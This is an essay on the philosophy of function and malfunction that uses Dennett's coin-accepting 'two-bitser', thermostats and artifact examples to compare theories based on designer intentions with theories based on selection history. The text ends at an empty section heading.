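# When a device counts as working: function, goals and representation

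## How one device can work for one goal and fail for another

In philosophy and engineering, a thing's function is what it is for, as opposed to everything it happens to do. A corkscrew is for drawing corks, but it can also scratch tables, weigh down paper and conduct electricity. Judgments of success and failure depend on this distinction. A device is a made mechanism with inputs and outputs, such as a thermostat or the coin tester in a vending machine. It obeys the same physical laws whether it works or fails, and those laws don't determine which outputs are errors. People count an output as an error when it falls short of a goal, the outcome against which they judge the device. The same output may be a success if they judge it by another goal.

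Questions about function and representation also arise for living things. Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, though most believe that nobody designed them. Philosophers of mind ask how a brain state can be wrong about the world when, like the state of a device, it is only the effect of its causes. Simple devices are useful in both discussions because everyone can see how they work, so any remaining disagreement must be about something other than the mechanism.

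### A coin acceptor in two countries

The best-known example comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. He described an ordinary soft-drink machine, built in the United States, with a component that accepts US quarters and rejects other objects. He called this component a "two-bitser", after the slang for 25 cents. When a quarter goes in, the component enters a physical state that Dennett labelled Q, and the sale goes ahead. The owner wants Q to occur whenever a US quarter goes in and at no other time. In any real mechanism, though, some slugs (worthless metal discs used to cheat such machines) also produce Q, and occasionally a genuine quarter doesn't.

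According to GAO's *U.S. Coins* (2015), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, American coin machines check one or more of a coin's diameter, thickness, weight and electromagnetic signature, an electronic reading that depends on the coin's metals and thickness. But a disc is a US quarter because the US Mint issued it, and no sensor in a drinks machine can measure that. The machine will therefore accept any other object that matches a quarter on the properties it checks.

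Panama's quarter-balboa has the same diameter (24.26 mm), thickness (1.75 mm), weight (5.67 g) and metals as a US quarter. Dennett reported, citing a coin dealer, that American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from quarter stock, and that standard vending machines could not tell the two coins apart, though a person can by looking at the design. He imagined someone shipping a two-bitser, a device built to accept US quarters, to Panama for use there. Nothing inside the device changes, and it accepts exactly what it accepted before. But the quarter-balboa, which was a kind of slug in the United States, is now the coin the device ought to accept, and the US quarter, in Dennett's account, is now the slug.

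How well the machine works can depend greatly on the goal. Suppose it has accepted 1,000 objects: 900 US quarters, 80 quarter-balboas, and 20 slugs of the same size and weight.

| Goal | Correct acceptances | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Detect US quarters | 900 | 100 |
| Detect quarter-balboas | 80 | 920 |
| Detect anything of a quarter's size and weight | 1,000 | 0 |

The same record of acceptances gives a score of 90, 8 or 100 per cent, depending on the goal. Rejections would have to be counted separately. If the machine also rejected 50 worn US quarters, those would count as 50 errors for an owner who wanted quarters and 50 successes for one who wanted only balboas.

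The goal is a real one, even though the perfect score is a little suspicious. Someone who sorts metal discs by size and weight might have this goal, and the machine could fail at it, for instance if a sensor drifted and nickels began to get through. If the goal were "accept whatever this machine accepts", the machine could not fail, so nobody could learn anything from its success.

The US dollar is legal tender in Panama, so Dennett's claim that US quarters become slugs there needs qualifying. Galindo (2021), in *Nuestro curioso y singular régimen monetario*, an essay on Panama's currency, traces this status to 1904, with the dollar valued at one balboa, and locates the present rule in the country's Fiscal Code. He mostly discusses paper money, and it is less clear whether the rule covers US coins. The state has used them, though. The Asamblea Nacional's *Ley No. 35 de 31 de octubre de 2006*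 (2006) authorised a one-off import of US five-cent pieces worth up to 300,000 balboas, or six million coins. A drinks seller in Panama City might therefore be content with any coin worth a quarter of a dollar. By that goal, the same 1,000 acceptances contain 980 successes and 20 errors. Moving the machine to Panama changes which acceptances count as mistakes only if the goal changes too.

### The general form

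"It works" is short for "it succeeds at this goal, in these conditions, by this standard." For the coin acceptor, let A be the set of objects that the machine accepts, and let G be the set that the goal requires it to accept. An object in A but not in G is a wrong acceptance, and an object in G but not in A is a wrong rejection. The conditions include the mix of objects that people put into the slot. The standard is the rule for deciding whether the machine succeeds given its errors, for example that no more than three acceptances in a hundred may be wrong.

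The sensors and the laws of physics determine what is in A, but not what is in G. The trip to Panama replaces G but leaves A unchanged.

Whether a device works can also change while the goal stays the same. With 100 wrong acceptances in 1,000, the two-bitser fails the three-in-a-hundred rule as a detector of US quarters. In an American town where nobody carries balboas, it accepts only the 900 quarters and the 20 slugs, so about 2 per cent of its acceptances are wrong and it passes. The machine is unchanged, but people no longer feed it balboas, which it cannot tell from quarters.

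The US Mint has faced the same problem on a national scale. It once estimated that it could save $83 million a year by making the nickel, dime and quarter out of plated steel. GAO reports that the Mint then ruled out the steel quarter because less valuable foreign coins would have had similar characteristics, and people could have used them as counterfeit quarters. Trade associations estimated that adapting about 22 million coin machines to steel-based coins would cost between $2.4 billion and $10 billion. GAO thought those figures might be too high, partly because the vending industry had assumed 7 million vending machines, compared with 4.5 million in an industry study. But nobody disputed that changing the coins' weight and metal would require changes to machines. No part of those machines would have broken, and their owners would still have wanted them to accept US coins, but the machines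 would have begun to fail because the coins had changed.

The number of errors a device can make and still be good enough depends on what those errors cost. If a vending machine accepts twenty slugs in a thousand sales at 25 cents each, its owner loses $5. If a finer sensor would cost more than $5 over those thousand sales, the crude machine is good enough, and Dennett remarks that engineers are wise to ignore such negligible abuse. A bank that used the same mechanism to count its customers' deposits would probably want a stricter limit on errors.

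### A thermostat in two rooms

A thermostat looks like a harder case for the idea that the goal lies outside the device, since its goal seems to be on the dial. A simple thermostat has a sensor that responds to air temperature, a set point that somebody chooses, and a switch that controls a heater. The switch closes and turns the heater on when the air cools to a fixed margin below the set point, then opens and turns it off when the air warms to the same margin above. Without the margin, the switch would click on and off every few moments. Engineers call this negative feedback, meaning that a departure from the set point causes a change in the opposite direction.

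Suppose a thermostat has a set point of 20 °C and a margin of one degree. The heater comes on at 19 °C and goes off at 21 °C. It needs time to warm up and stays hot for a while after switching off, so the room drifts between 18.5 °C and 21.5 °C several times a day. If the people in the living room are comfortable anywhere between 18 °C and 22 °C, the thermostat succeeds all day.

Now suppose a wine store has an identical thermostat, and the wine will spoil unless the temperature stays within half a degree of 13 °C. The owner turns the dial down to 13. If the heater and the room respond as before, the temperature drifts between 11.5 °C and 14.5 °C, because turning the dial lowers the range without narrowing it. Nobody in the living room noticed a three-degree swing, but in the wine store it ruins the wine.

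Malfunction is narrower than failure to meet a goal. A device malfunctions when it fails to perform its function even though someone is using it properly, in the conditions its makers built it for. If the switch contacts in the living-room thermostat weld together and the heater never goes off, the thermostat has malfunctioned. The thermostat in the wine store is the wrong one for the job, but it hasn't malfunctioned, and a repairer who took it apart would find no fault in it.

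The dial also specifies only part of the goal. It sets a temperature, but it doesn't specify how far the temperature may stray, which is the only difference between the goals for the living room and the wine store. It also doesn't specify what should be at that temperature. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor may stay close to 20 °C while the room sinks to 16 °C, with the switch still opening and closing at the usual points. The thermostat is then doing well if the goal is to keep the sensor near 20 °C, but failing if the goal is to keep the people in the room warm.

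This matters for a once-popular theory of goal-directed behaviour. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his colleagues proposed that to call the behaviour of an animal or a machine goal-directed means nothing more than "purpose controlled by feed-back", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) recounts. Feedback explains why a room with a thermostat returns to its old temperature after someone has left a window open. It explains which state the mechanism settles into but, as the lamp shows, not whether settling there is a success. And a coin acceptor of the kind Dennett described needs no feedback, yet its owner can still count its errors. According to the same entry, explicit accounts of this type have since fallen out of favour in biology, though some newer theories of self-maintaining organisms build on them.

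### What a thing does and what it is for

Every device has many effects, and most of them are not part of its function. A coin acceptor rattles, and a thermostat clicks. The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. William Harvey, the physician who worked out the circulation of the blood, called pumping the heart's chief function in 1616, and no biologist would say its chief function is to make the noise.

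Being useful is not enough to make an effect a function. The noise a heart makes is useful, since a doctor who hears an irregular beat may save the patient's life, but the heart's function is to pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of noses, which hold up spectacles very well but are not for holding up spectacles. The chapter *Function and Teleology* describes two ways to distinguish functions from other useful effects. The first appeals to the reason why the thing exists. Manufacturers put windscreen wipers on cars because they remove water, and hearts exist because natural selection favoured them for pumping, not for the noise. The second appeals to what the thing does for the larger system around it. The beating of the heart typically contributes to some important activity of that system, and the noise does not. The two approaches usually agree about hearts,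 but they may disagree about a coin acceptor that has been moved to another country.

A function also differs from a mere effect in that something unable to perform its function counts as impaired. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), a man called Joe has a damaged pineal gland, a small gland in the brain, that can't secrete melatonin. Biologists can call the gland impaired because secreting melatonin is still its function. Similarly, a coin acceptor that can't accept coins because its chute is jammed is still a coin acceptor, but a broken one. A heart that pumped well but made no sound would not be impaired, because the sound is a mere effect.

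People often say that the gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin. The phrase carries no moral weight here, though it sounds like a demand. A landmine is supposed to explode when a farmer treads on it, and if it doesn't, it has malfunctioned, even though the failure is welcome. According to the same encyclopedia entry, philosophers who rely on functions to explain thought take such norms to be descriptive. On this view, the claim that a thing has a certain function implies nothing about what anybody ought to do unless someone adds a further premise. Understanding this clears up much of the confusion about the "normativity" of function, but it leaves open which facts claims about function describe.

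### Borrowed meaning

We could also give state Q a meaning, such as "here is a US quarter". A device that enters Q when given a slug would then seem to have misidentified the slug as a quarter. Philosophers use "intentionality" for this property of being about something. It is a technical term with no special link to doing things on purpose. Beliefs, desires, maps and sentences all have intentionality.

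A blue line on a map is about a river only because mapmakers and readers use it that way. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it comes from the purposes of others. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes original intentionality as intentionality "that does not derive from other intentionality". Human thought is the usual candidate, if there is any original intentionality.

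When Dennett first raised his example in conversation with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Fodor called it irrelevant. He argued that a vending machine has only derived intentionality, so its "errors" are a matter of how its users choose to talk, and a theory of real thought can ignore them. The philosopher John Searle held the same view of artifacts. Dennett agreed with them about the machine but disagreed about people. He imagined a man, Jones, who is taken to a planet with animals that look just like horses but belong to another species. When Jones sees one, has he mistaken it for a horse or correctly recognised one of the local animals? As Dennett read them, Fodor and Searle were sure that there must be a fact about what Jones's state really means, even if nobody could discover it. Dennett thought there need be no such fact, just as there is none for the coin acceptor. In his view, human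 intentionality is also derived, from natural selection, which has no intentions of its own.

As Dennett's opponents point out, it is hard to believe that the content of one's own thought is open in the way that Q's is. But that intuition does not explain how the content gets fixed, and his example is a fair way to ask for an explanation. The explanation must account for error. If a state represented whatever caused it, a small fox that caused someone to believe a cat was there would become part of what the belief was about, and the belief could never be false. A theory of representation therefore has to allow a state to occur when what it represents is absent. Teleosemantics is a family of theories meant to allow this by appeal to the functions of the mechanisms that produce or use the state.

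The general form of success can be applied to any goal, so the notion of function has to determine which goals count for a device. A two-bitser works decently as a doorstop and very badly as a parachute, yet nobody regards it as a failed parachute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of biology largely agree on what an account of the difference between goals that count and goals that don't should do, although not all of them accept every item: it should give functions a role in explanation, distinguish them from lucky usefulness, and allow for malfunction.

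There is no settled account of what fixes the goal that counts. On one view, the intentions of designers and users fix it. The engineers who built the two-bitser had US quarters in mind and the Panamanian seller has balboas in mind, so this view needs a way to decide whose intentions prevail. On a second view, function depends on a history of selection, and the machine may acquire a new function if someone picks it out for the way it handles balboas. On a third, the function is what the coin acceptor now does for the vending machine, regardless of either history. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Teleological Explanations* (2025) objects that accounts tied to the present have trouble telling a function from a side effect unless they rely on the human habit of treating some effects as special. People who hold the fourth view accept that habit and take the function to be whatever an observer's most useful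 description makes it. Supporters of the four views can agree on every physical fact about the machine in Panama and still disagree about whether it has just made a mistake.

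## The view that designers and users set the standard

On the most direct account of function, a device is for whatever its designers or users intend it to do. The engineers who built the two-bitser wanted it to accept US quarters. Anyone who knows that can tell which of its acceptances are right and which are wrong, without asking how many such machines there have been or how well they worked. The philosopher Karen Neander explains the functions of birds' wings by natural selection, but she thinks artifacts need no such history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, she holds that a designer only has to believe or hope that a thing will have some effect and select it for that purpose.

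### Purposes that come before any use

*Function and forethought in design* (Bamford 2021) makes a strong case for explaining function by intentions, because a device can have a function before it has done anything. The first moon-landing vehicle had no predecessors, yet it was for landing on the moon. A fire escape is for escaping from fire even if the building never burns. The exits from an open spectator stand are also for escape, even if no full stand has ever burned down. Australia's building code requires these exits to be at least 1.25 metres wide in total if the stand holds 120 people, and 3 metres if it holds 280. The code also covers sizes of stand that may never be built, and its figures rest on calculation, simulation, tests and some guesswork, as well as on experience.

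The view also makes sense of things that never work. Lotions for baldness were once popular, though they didn't make hair grow. They didn't make men taller either, but nobody counts that as a failure. Neither effect ever occurred, so the difference can't lie in anything the lotions did. Bamford attributes it to what people had in mind when they made, advertised and used the lotions.

Searle holds a broader version of the view, in which observers and users assign functions to objects, and nothing in an object's physics makes one of its effects a function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls the functions of artifacts "agentive", to distinguish them from the "non-agentive" functions of biological traits. Some agentive functions, which he calls status functions, depend very little on the object's physical properties. For example, gold ingots and bitcoin have both served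 as money because people collectively accepted them as money.

A drinks machine like the two-bitser needs some functions that depend on people's acceptance and others that depend on physical structure. A quarter is worth 25 cents because people accept it at that value, and they could have chosen a different disc. But the two-bitser can tell a quarter from a slug only if its sensors respond differently to the two, whatever people accept.

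### Why wanting is not enough

In *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, de Ridder (2006) rejects any theory that equates a thing's function with what its designer meant it to do. He gives the example of a mad designer who sets out to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. If the intention were enough, the result would be a spacecraft, though presumably a faulty one. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, borrows an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom, in which someone pushes dirt into a pile and announces that it is a chair, but hasn't made a chair.

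The philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas therefore ask for more than an intention. In *Produced to Use* (2009), Houkes and Vermaas treat artifacts as belonging to "use plans". A use plan is a series of considered actions towards some practical goal, at least one of which involves handling the artifact. In the version of their theory that de Ridder quotes, a person is justified in ascribing a capacity to an artifact as its function, relative to a use plan, if and only if three conditions hold:

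1. The person believes that the artifact has the capacity when someone uses it according to the plan, and that if the plan succeeds, it will succeed partly because of that capacity.
2. The person can justify both beliefs. An engineer might appeal to test results, and a customer to the label on the box.
3. The people who developed the plan deliberately selected the artifact for that capacity and communicated the plan to others.

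The matchstick spacecraft fails the second condition, since nobody has good evidence that matchsticks can fly in space. The two-bitser meets all three as a detector of US quarters. It can also meet them in Panama as a detector of quarter-balboas, if a seller who knows that it accepts those coins chooses it for that reason and explains the arrangement to her staff. The device then has one function relative to the engineers' plan and another relative to the seller's.

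The theory handles broken things less well. De Ridder imagines that a practical joker has removed the microphone from his phone. While De Ridder doesn't know this, he justifiably believes that the phone can carry his voice, so he can still ascribe that function to it. Once he finds out, he no longer has the belief, and the first condition fails. The phone would then lose its function when he discovered the fault, which is absurd.

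De Ridder repairs the view by letting the person believe that the phone has *or should have* the capacity. This looks circular, because "should" is what a theory of function was meant to explain. He can avoid the circle by taking "should" to mean that the phone would have carried the person's voice if nobody had interfered with it. But someone must then decide which changes count as interference. Taking out a microphone does and replacing a worn battery presumably doesn't, but it is hard to see any difference except that the first makes the phone unfit for its purpose.

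In the same paper de Ridder explains well why saying that a device is "supposed to" do something has more force than predicting that it will. If a car has always lulled a child to sleep, her parents may complain that it ought to do so tonight. They have a much better complaint if the car won't start, and they would have had that complaint even on the day they bought it, before they had driven it anywhere. They can rely on competent engineers having designed it for transport, and the law gives buyers rights against makers who let them down.

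### Baker's two conditions for malfunction

Intentions also help to distinguish malfunctions precisely from other failures. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, Baker (2009) proposes that an artifact malfunctions if and only if it fails to perform its intended function, which must be physically possible to perform, when a competent operator tries to use it for that function in the conditions its designers made it for.

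Baker only wants to separate malfunctions from everything else, but her conditions also show what has gone wrong in the other cases.

| Case | What is missing | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| A driver presses the brake pedal and the car keeps its speed | Nothing | Malfunction |
| A car won't start because it has no petrol | The conditions its designers made it for | Wrong conditions |
| A two-year-old can't get a computer to do anything | A competent operator | Misuse |
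| An amulet fails to harm its owner's enemies | A physically possible function | Impossible goal |
| A perpetual motion machine stops | A physically possible function | Impossible goal |
| The petrol tank of a Ford Pinto explodes on impact | Nothing, in Baker's view | Malfunction caused by bad design |

According to Baker, the amulet and the perpetual motion machine have functions, because by "amulet" she means a thing that somebody intends to protect its user and harm her enemies. But they can't malfunction. This is hard to reconcile with de Ridder's verdict on the matchstick spacecraft, which somebody also intends for an impossible job. Houkes and Vermaas's second condition offers one way to distinguish the amulet from the spacecraft. People who trusted amulets may have had testimony, however poor, to support their belief, while the mad designer has no support at all.

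The Ford Pinto is a harder case than Baker allows. She lists its fuel tank among sources of malfunction, alongside soft metal in a key and too much sand in mortar. But if Ford's designers had made the car only for ordinary driving, a collision would fall outside the conditions they made it for, just as an empty tank does, and the explosion would not be a malfunction. Almost no failure would count as a malfunction if designers planned for very little. To keep Baker's verdict, we have to count the conditions that designers ought to have expected, which include collisions because everyone knows that cars crash. But then the standard no longer comes only from what the designers had in mind.

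It can also be unclear who counts as the "operator" of a machine that strangers use. A customer who puts a slug in the two-bitser is trying to cheat, so he hardly counts as a competent operator using it for its intended function. The owner does count as one, and she loses 25 cents when the machine accepts the slug.

Baker's definition covers events, so it doesn't apply to a faulty device while it is idle. Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, fill this gap with a distinction that Jansen had drawn earlier. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug *has a malfunction* even while it sits in the garage, because it wouldn't start if someone tried. It *is malfunctioning* only when someone tries to start it and it doesn't start. Mechanics inspect cars to find malfunctions that are already present, preferably before they cause a failure in use.

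### Good and bad as reasons

Franssen, in *The normativity of artefacts*, analyses "This is a good drill" as a claim about what someone has reason to do, although it sounds like a description of the drill. The claim is that the drill has certain features that give a person who wants a hole a reason to use it. Calling it a malfunctioning drill claims that its features give a person a reason not to use it for drilling.

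A malfunction gives the user a reason not to use a device for its function, but that reason may not apply to other uses. The owner of a burnt-out iron has a reason not to iron with it, but it makes a better paperweight than a working iron because nobody will need it for ironing. The reason also need not be conclusive. A bank robber whose gun has jammed may still find that waving it is enough to threaten people.

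Franssen adds that the user must know the artifact's use plan and have the abilities it requires, and that the circumstances must fit the plan. Otherwise a good car would give a twelve-year-old a reason to drive herself to school. On his analysis, a thing can also be good of its kind but bad for a narrower job. A very sharp knife is a good knife but a poor one for slitting the uncut pages of a book, and the thermostat that ruined the wine can likewise be a good thermostat.

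Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, objects that a device can do its job without being good. In the 1920s a Dr Geyser developed the Tricho System, which removed unwanted hair by exposing the client's face to X-rays for four minutes, often once a week for several months. It removed the hair but also caused skin disease and cancer, and the US Food and Drug Administration banned it in the 1940s. Franssen's analysis seems to count it as a good hair remover. Franssen could reply that he speaks only of *a* reason to use a thing, which much stronger reasons may outweigh. His analysis would then not recommend X-rays, but most people would still hesitate to call the machine good, so I think Vaesen is right about the word "good". The example also matters to the argument about function, because the Tricho System harmed its clients without malfunctioning.

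Reasons alone can't explain malfunction either. Everyone has a reason not to use a sugar cube for flying, but as Franssen remarks, a sugar cube isn't a malfunctioning aeroplane. Similarly, a screwdriver that won't fit under the lid of a paint tin isn't a malfunctioning tin opener. The sugar cube, unlike a grounded airliner, has no history of design as an aeroplane. In Franssen's account, the reasons explain what is bad about a malfunction, and the design history determines which useless objects can malfunction.

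### Whether a broken telephone is a telephone

Philosophers who study adjectives call one "subsective" if the thing it describes still belongs to the kind, as a small dog is still a dog, and "privative" if it doesn't, as a fake gun is not a gun. The logicians Bjørn Jespersen and Massimiliano Carrara have asked which kind of adjective "malfunctioning" is. A malfunctioning telephone is still a telephone on the subsective reading but not on the privative one. On either reading, Toyoshima and Jansen report, it can't do what telephones do. They suspect that the answer depends largely on how people define the kind. For example, a smartphone that can't make calls but does everything else might or might not still be a smartphone.

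The subsective reading fits ordinary cases better. People take a broken television to a repairer because it is still a television. Franssen points out that early prototypes of the jet engine were jet engines even though they often exploded or collapsed within seconds of ignition. But De Ridder concedes that it would be hard to call something a television after someone had smashed it into a thousand pieces with a jackhammer.

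A theory that ties function too closely to present ability can't account for these judgments. Toyoshima and Jansen discuss the current version of Basic Formal Ontology, an international standard for classifying things in information systems, in which functions are a kind of disposition. A disposition in this sense depends on a thing's physical make-up, so the car loses its disposition to start when fuel soaks the ignition plug. If its function is that disposition, it loses the function too. Malfunction would then be impossible, because a thing can't fail to perform a function it doesn't have. A theory based on intentions avoids this result, because damage to a car doesn't change what its designers meant it to do.

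### Whether malfunction is in the world

Baker accepts that there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that is no longer a hammer. She concludes that the world itself is vague at that point, whereas many metaphysicians would conclude that "hammer" is only a label. She discusses the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up on 1 February 2003 after its left wing was damaged during launch. Peter van Inwagen's view, as Baker describes it, is that no shuttle ever existed, only tiny particles "arranged space-shuttle-wise". On David Lewis's views, as she applies them, the shuttle existed but was only a collection of particles, though as far as she knows he never discussed artifacts explicitly. On either account, nothing went out of existence when the shuttle broke up. The particles moved apart under the same laws as before, and people stopped calling them a shuttle.

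Baker calls these views "deflationary" and thinks they leave out the malfunction. An arrangement of particles is a malfunction only in relation to human concepts and interests, and her opponents infer that malfunction lies in the concepts. Baker replies that the particles *constituted* the shuttle without being identical to it. Pieces of wood and steel likewise constitute a hammer when they have the right shape and someone intends them for pounding. On her view, the shuttle's intended function was part of what it was, so its failure was as real as the shuttle.

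Baker's best argument is about things that depend on minds. Nobody could be in debt in a world without beliefs and intentions, but a debtor can't get rid of a debt by deciding that it is only a concept. If everything that depends on minds were unreal, carburettors would be classed with dreams, which Baker thinks is plainly wrong. I find this a persuasive defence of talking about malfunction without embarrassment. It doesn't settle which events are malfunctions, since Baker and van Inwagen could agree on every finding of an accident inquiry. Baker also acknowledges that she has no theory of normativity.

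### When makers and users disagree

If a device's function depends on people's intentions, it matters whose. In 1860 New York City began to require large tenements without a fireproof internal stair to have balconies and stairs on the outside. The city and the designers intended these as fire escapes. Bamford describes how many were so badly built that they were almost useless in a fire, but cramped families used them every day as extra room for storing goods, drying washing and sleeping.

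The philosopher Beth Preston thinks that a designer's intention isn't enough to settle such cases. She argues that if a designer's purpose can establish a function, a user's can do so equally well, and that favouring the designer is arbitrary. She adds that a lone designer doesn't know or control enough to determine how other people will use and reproduce a thing. Dennett goes further and leaves the decision to users. Psychologists have tested whose purpose people go by when they classify artifacts, but people's judgments wouldn't by themselves show whether Preston is right.

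Bamford answers that designers work to a brief, a statement of what the thing must do and in what conditions. A good brief expresses what users will want, so the designer has an obligation to them and no special privilege over them. Tenants who dried their washing on the fire escape would still have wanted it to get them out of a burning building. He also points out that New York kept putting up fire escapes because the law required them, and that blocking one was an offence, even if magistrates were reluctant to punish it. He argues against Dennett that if users decided what a thing is for, any railing a fleeing spectator jumped over would become an exit.

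That last argument is too quick, since Dennett could mean the settled practice of many users. De Ridder thinks a new use can give an artifact a new proper function once that use is widespread and standard. The fire escape example also supports Preston's view more than Bamford admits. The fire escape's purpose stayed fixed because a city council, inspectors and courts enforced it, and a designer's intention alone could not have done that. The two-bitser's brief doesn't settle the machine's function in Panama, where the seller intends it for balboas, which nobody who wrote the brief had thought of. Houkes and Vermaas can give the machine a function relative to each plan, but they have no further answer to which of these is *the* function.

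On Preston's own view, proper functions come from a history of use and reproduction, so the first can opener had no proper function. She allows that a working prototype has a function of another kind, through what it contributes to a wider system of storing and opening food, but a prototype that doesn't work has neither kind of function. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, but it is less strange given that Preston can still say the failed prototype fell short of its inventor's goal, though not that it malfunctioned.

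She also doubts that intentions are the right place to start. People can intend to use a plate as a saucer for a potted plant only in a culture that already has plates and potted plants, and in her view the same social process reproduces both the plates and the intentions. The seller in Panama could choose the two-bitser for balboas only because coins, drinks machines and the habit of putting coins into the machines already existed.

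## The view that a history of selection sets the standard

A drinks company that is happy with its coin acceptors orders more of the same model. The factory copies the old design, the copies accept quarters, and the company orders again. On the second view of function, each new copy has the function of accepting quarters because of this history, whatever the people at the factory now intend. Supporters of the view explain hearts the same way. An animal's heart comes from a long line of earlier hearts, and the line continued because those hearts pumped blood.

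### Wright's formula

The American philosopher Larry Wright gave this idea its first developed defence in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula from a book he published three years later. The function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there; and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Accepting quarters meets both conditions for the two-bitser in an American drinks machine. The machine accepts quarters as a result of having the two-bitser, and the two-bitser is in the machine because it accepts quarters. The two-bitser also rattles, but nobody installed it for the rattle, so rattling meets only the first condition.

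The second condition seems to let an effect explain its own cause. A kidney must already be in the body before it can filter blood, so its filtering can hardly explain how it got there. *Function and Teleology* describes the usual answer, which is that earlier kidneys filtered blood, the animals that had them survived to reproduce, and their offspring grew kidneys too. Some biologists had already made the connection. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz wrote in 1963 that a cat has sharp, curved claws "to catch mice with". He explained that he meant only that catching mice helped cats to survive, so natural selection bred cats with claws of that shape.

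Wright wanted one formula that would cover both organisms and artifacts, and that even people who believe in divine creation could use in biology. He therefore left the "because" open, so that X might be there because of what it did, does or will do. But the formula then counted too many effects as functions. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go, his grip persists because it lets the current through, so the formula makes letting the current through the grip's function. Wright conceded the point and added that the consequence must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it must be adaptive.

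His first condition causes a different problem. A two-bitser with a jammed chute accepts no quarters, so accepting quarters is not a consequence of its being there. The formula therefore seems to imply that the jammed device no longer has the function of accepting quarters, whereas its owner would say that it has this function and is failing to perform it.

Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the previous twenty years of debate had refined Wright's idea, though several of the philosophers involved denied this. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, is one of them, claiming that her theory and Wright's don't overlap at all. She objects that Wright refused to read "because X does Z" as "because things like X have done Z in the past". He allowed that an organ might be there now because of what is true of such organs now, and she says he doesn't explain how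 a present truth could cause a present fact.

### Copies, and what explains the copying

Millikan, an American philosopher, puts the past into the definition. Her full account takes up two chapters of an earlier book, but she gives a rough version of it. An item can have F as its "proper function" in either of two ways. The first applies to copies, and it has three parts:

1. The item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy.
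2. Those earlier items actually did F, partly because they had the features that the item has copied from them.
3. The item exists because they did F.

The features copied in a new two-bitser include the tests for size, weight and metal. Earlier two-bitsers accepted quarters because of these tests, and the factory made the new one because the earlier ones accepted quarters. The factory also copied their rattle, but the rattle doesn't explain why it made the new one.

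A thing does not get a function just by resembling something it was not copied from. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar, but it isn't one. Millikan says that if a glacier happened to leave scratches on a rock in the shape of the word "green", the scratches would not be a word for green.

Millikan's theory deals easily with the jammed two-bitser because it bases function on a device's history rather than its present abilities. The jammed device came from the same line as the working ones and exists for the same reason, so it has the same function, which it fails to perform. People who tie function to present ability have trouble with broken things, and they often reply that *typical* hearts pump. Millikan answers that this doesn't explain why an atypical heart that can't pump belongs to the same class as the others.

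The typical member may also fail. Most mating displays may well attract no mate. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, even though that is what sperm are for. Capraru repeats this example of hers in *Teleological functional explanations*. A few successes can keep a line going if it would have died out without them. So how often things of a kind succeed doesn't determine their function.

### Normal conditions

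An account of malfunction must also allow for working devices that fail because the conditions are wrong. Millikan's desk lamp lights up when she presses the switch, but not if she has unplugged it, dropped it in water or heated it to 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. People dismiss such cases by saying that the lamp works "under normal conditions", and she asks what that means.

"Normal conditions" can't mean the conditions in which the lamp works properly, because the phrase was supposed to explain what working properly is. It can't mean average conditions either, because the average over the universe is nearly empty space at close to absolute zero. Averaging only over the places where things of that kind are found doesn't solve the problem. Millikan imagines that someone has thrown every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. The average conditions for mice would then be those of outer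 space, and the main thing Amos would be disposed to do in "normal" conditions is explode. Normal conditions can't be the best possible ones either, because the best conditions for a mouse include a world without cats.

Her answer is that history determines which conditions are normal. The normal conditions for a mouse's behaviour are roughly those mice were in when such behaviour actually helped them to survive. A shark has a different history, so its normal conditions are different and include being under water.

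For the two-bitser, normal conditions would include a power supply, an upright machine and US coins of the usual weight and metal. If the Mint had gone ahead with its steel quarter, two-bitsers would have rejected it, but in conditions unlike any in which their predecessors had succeeded, so they would have failed without malfunctioning. Baker reaches the same conclusion by asking what conditions the designers made the device for, whereas Millikan can reach it without referring to the designers.

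### A definition like "water is H2O"

William Harvey knew nothing about natural selection when he announced the heart's function. Several philosophers, including Wright, have argued from this that selection can't be part of what "function" means. Millikan agrees that people don't have selection in mind when they use the word, but she isn't trying to describe what they have in mind. Her definition is like the scientific definition of gold as the element with atomic number 79. People could recognise gold, and make mistakes about it, long before anyone knew its atomic number.

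She accepts the risk of such a definition, which is that functions might have turned out to have nothing in common, just as jade turned out to be two different minerals. But she claims that a surprising variety of things, including organs, words, customs and tools, have their functions because of histories of the kind she describes. She leaves out things that merely *function as* something, such as a rock that someone uses as a paperweight.

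### Functions for things without ancestors

The second way to have a proper function is to get it from a producer. In Millikan's example, which Capraru recounts, the mechanism that changes a chameleon's colour has the function of hiding the animal, because earlier mechanisms did so. If the chameleon moves to leaves of a shade that none of its ancestors met, its skin takes on a new pattern of pigment, which isn't a copy of anything. The pattern still has the function of hiding the chameleon against those leaves, because the mechanism does its job by producing such patterns. Millikan calls this a "derived" proper function.

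Millikan treats human intentions as producers too. An intention to build a device that opens cans has the function of producing such a device, and the device derives its function from the intention. So for most tools her theory agrees with those of the last section. They disagree about the intention itself, since Millikan thinks it has a function, and hence a standard of success, only through a history.

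Theories based on copying and theories based only on intentions also differ on effects that nobody intended. Artiga, in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, discusses totem poles, which have the function of strengthening a group's identity even if no member ever had this in mind. If that effect explains why people went on making totem poles, a theory based on copying can count it as a function, but a theory based only on intentions can't.

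### Neander and Garson

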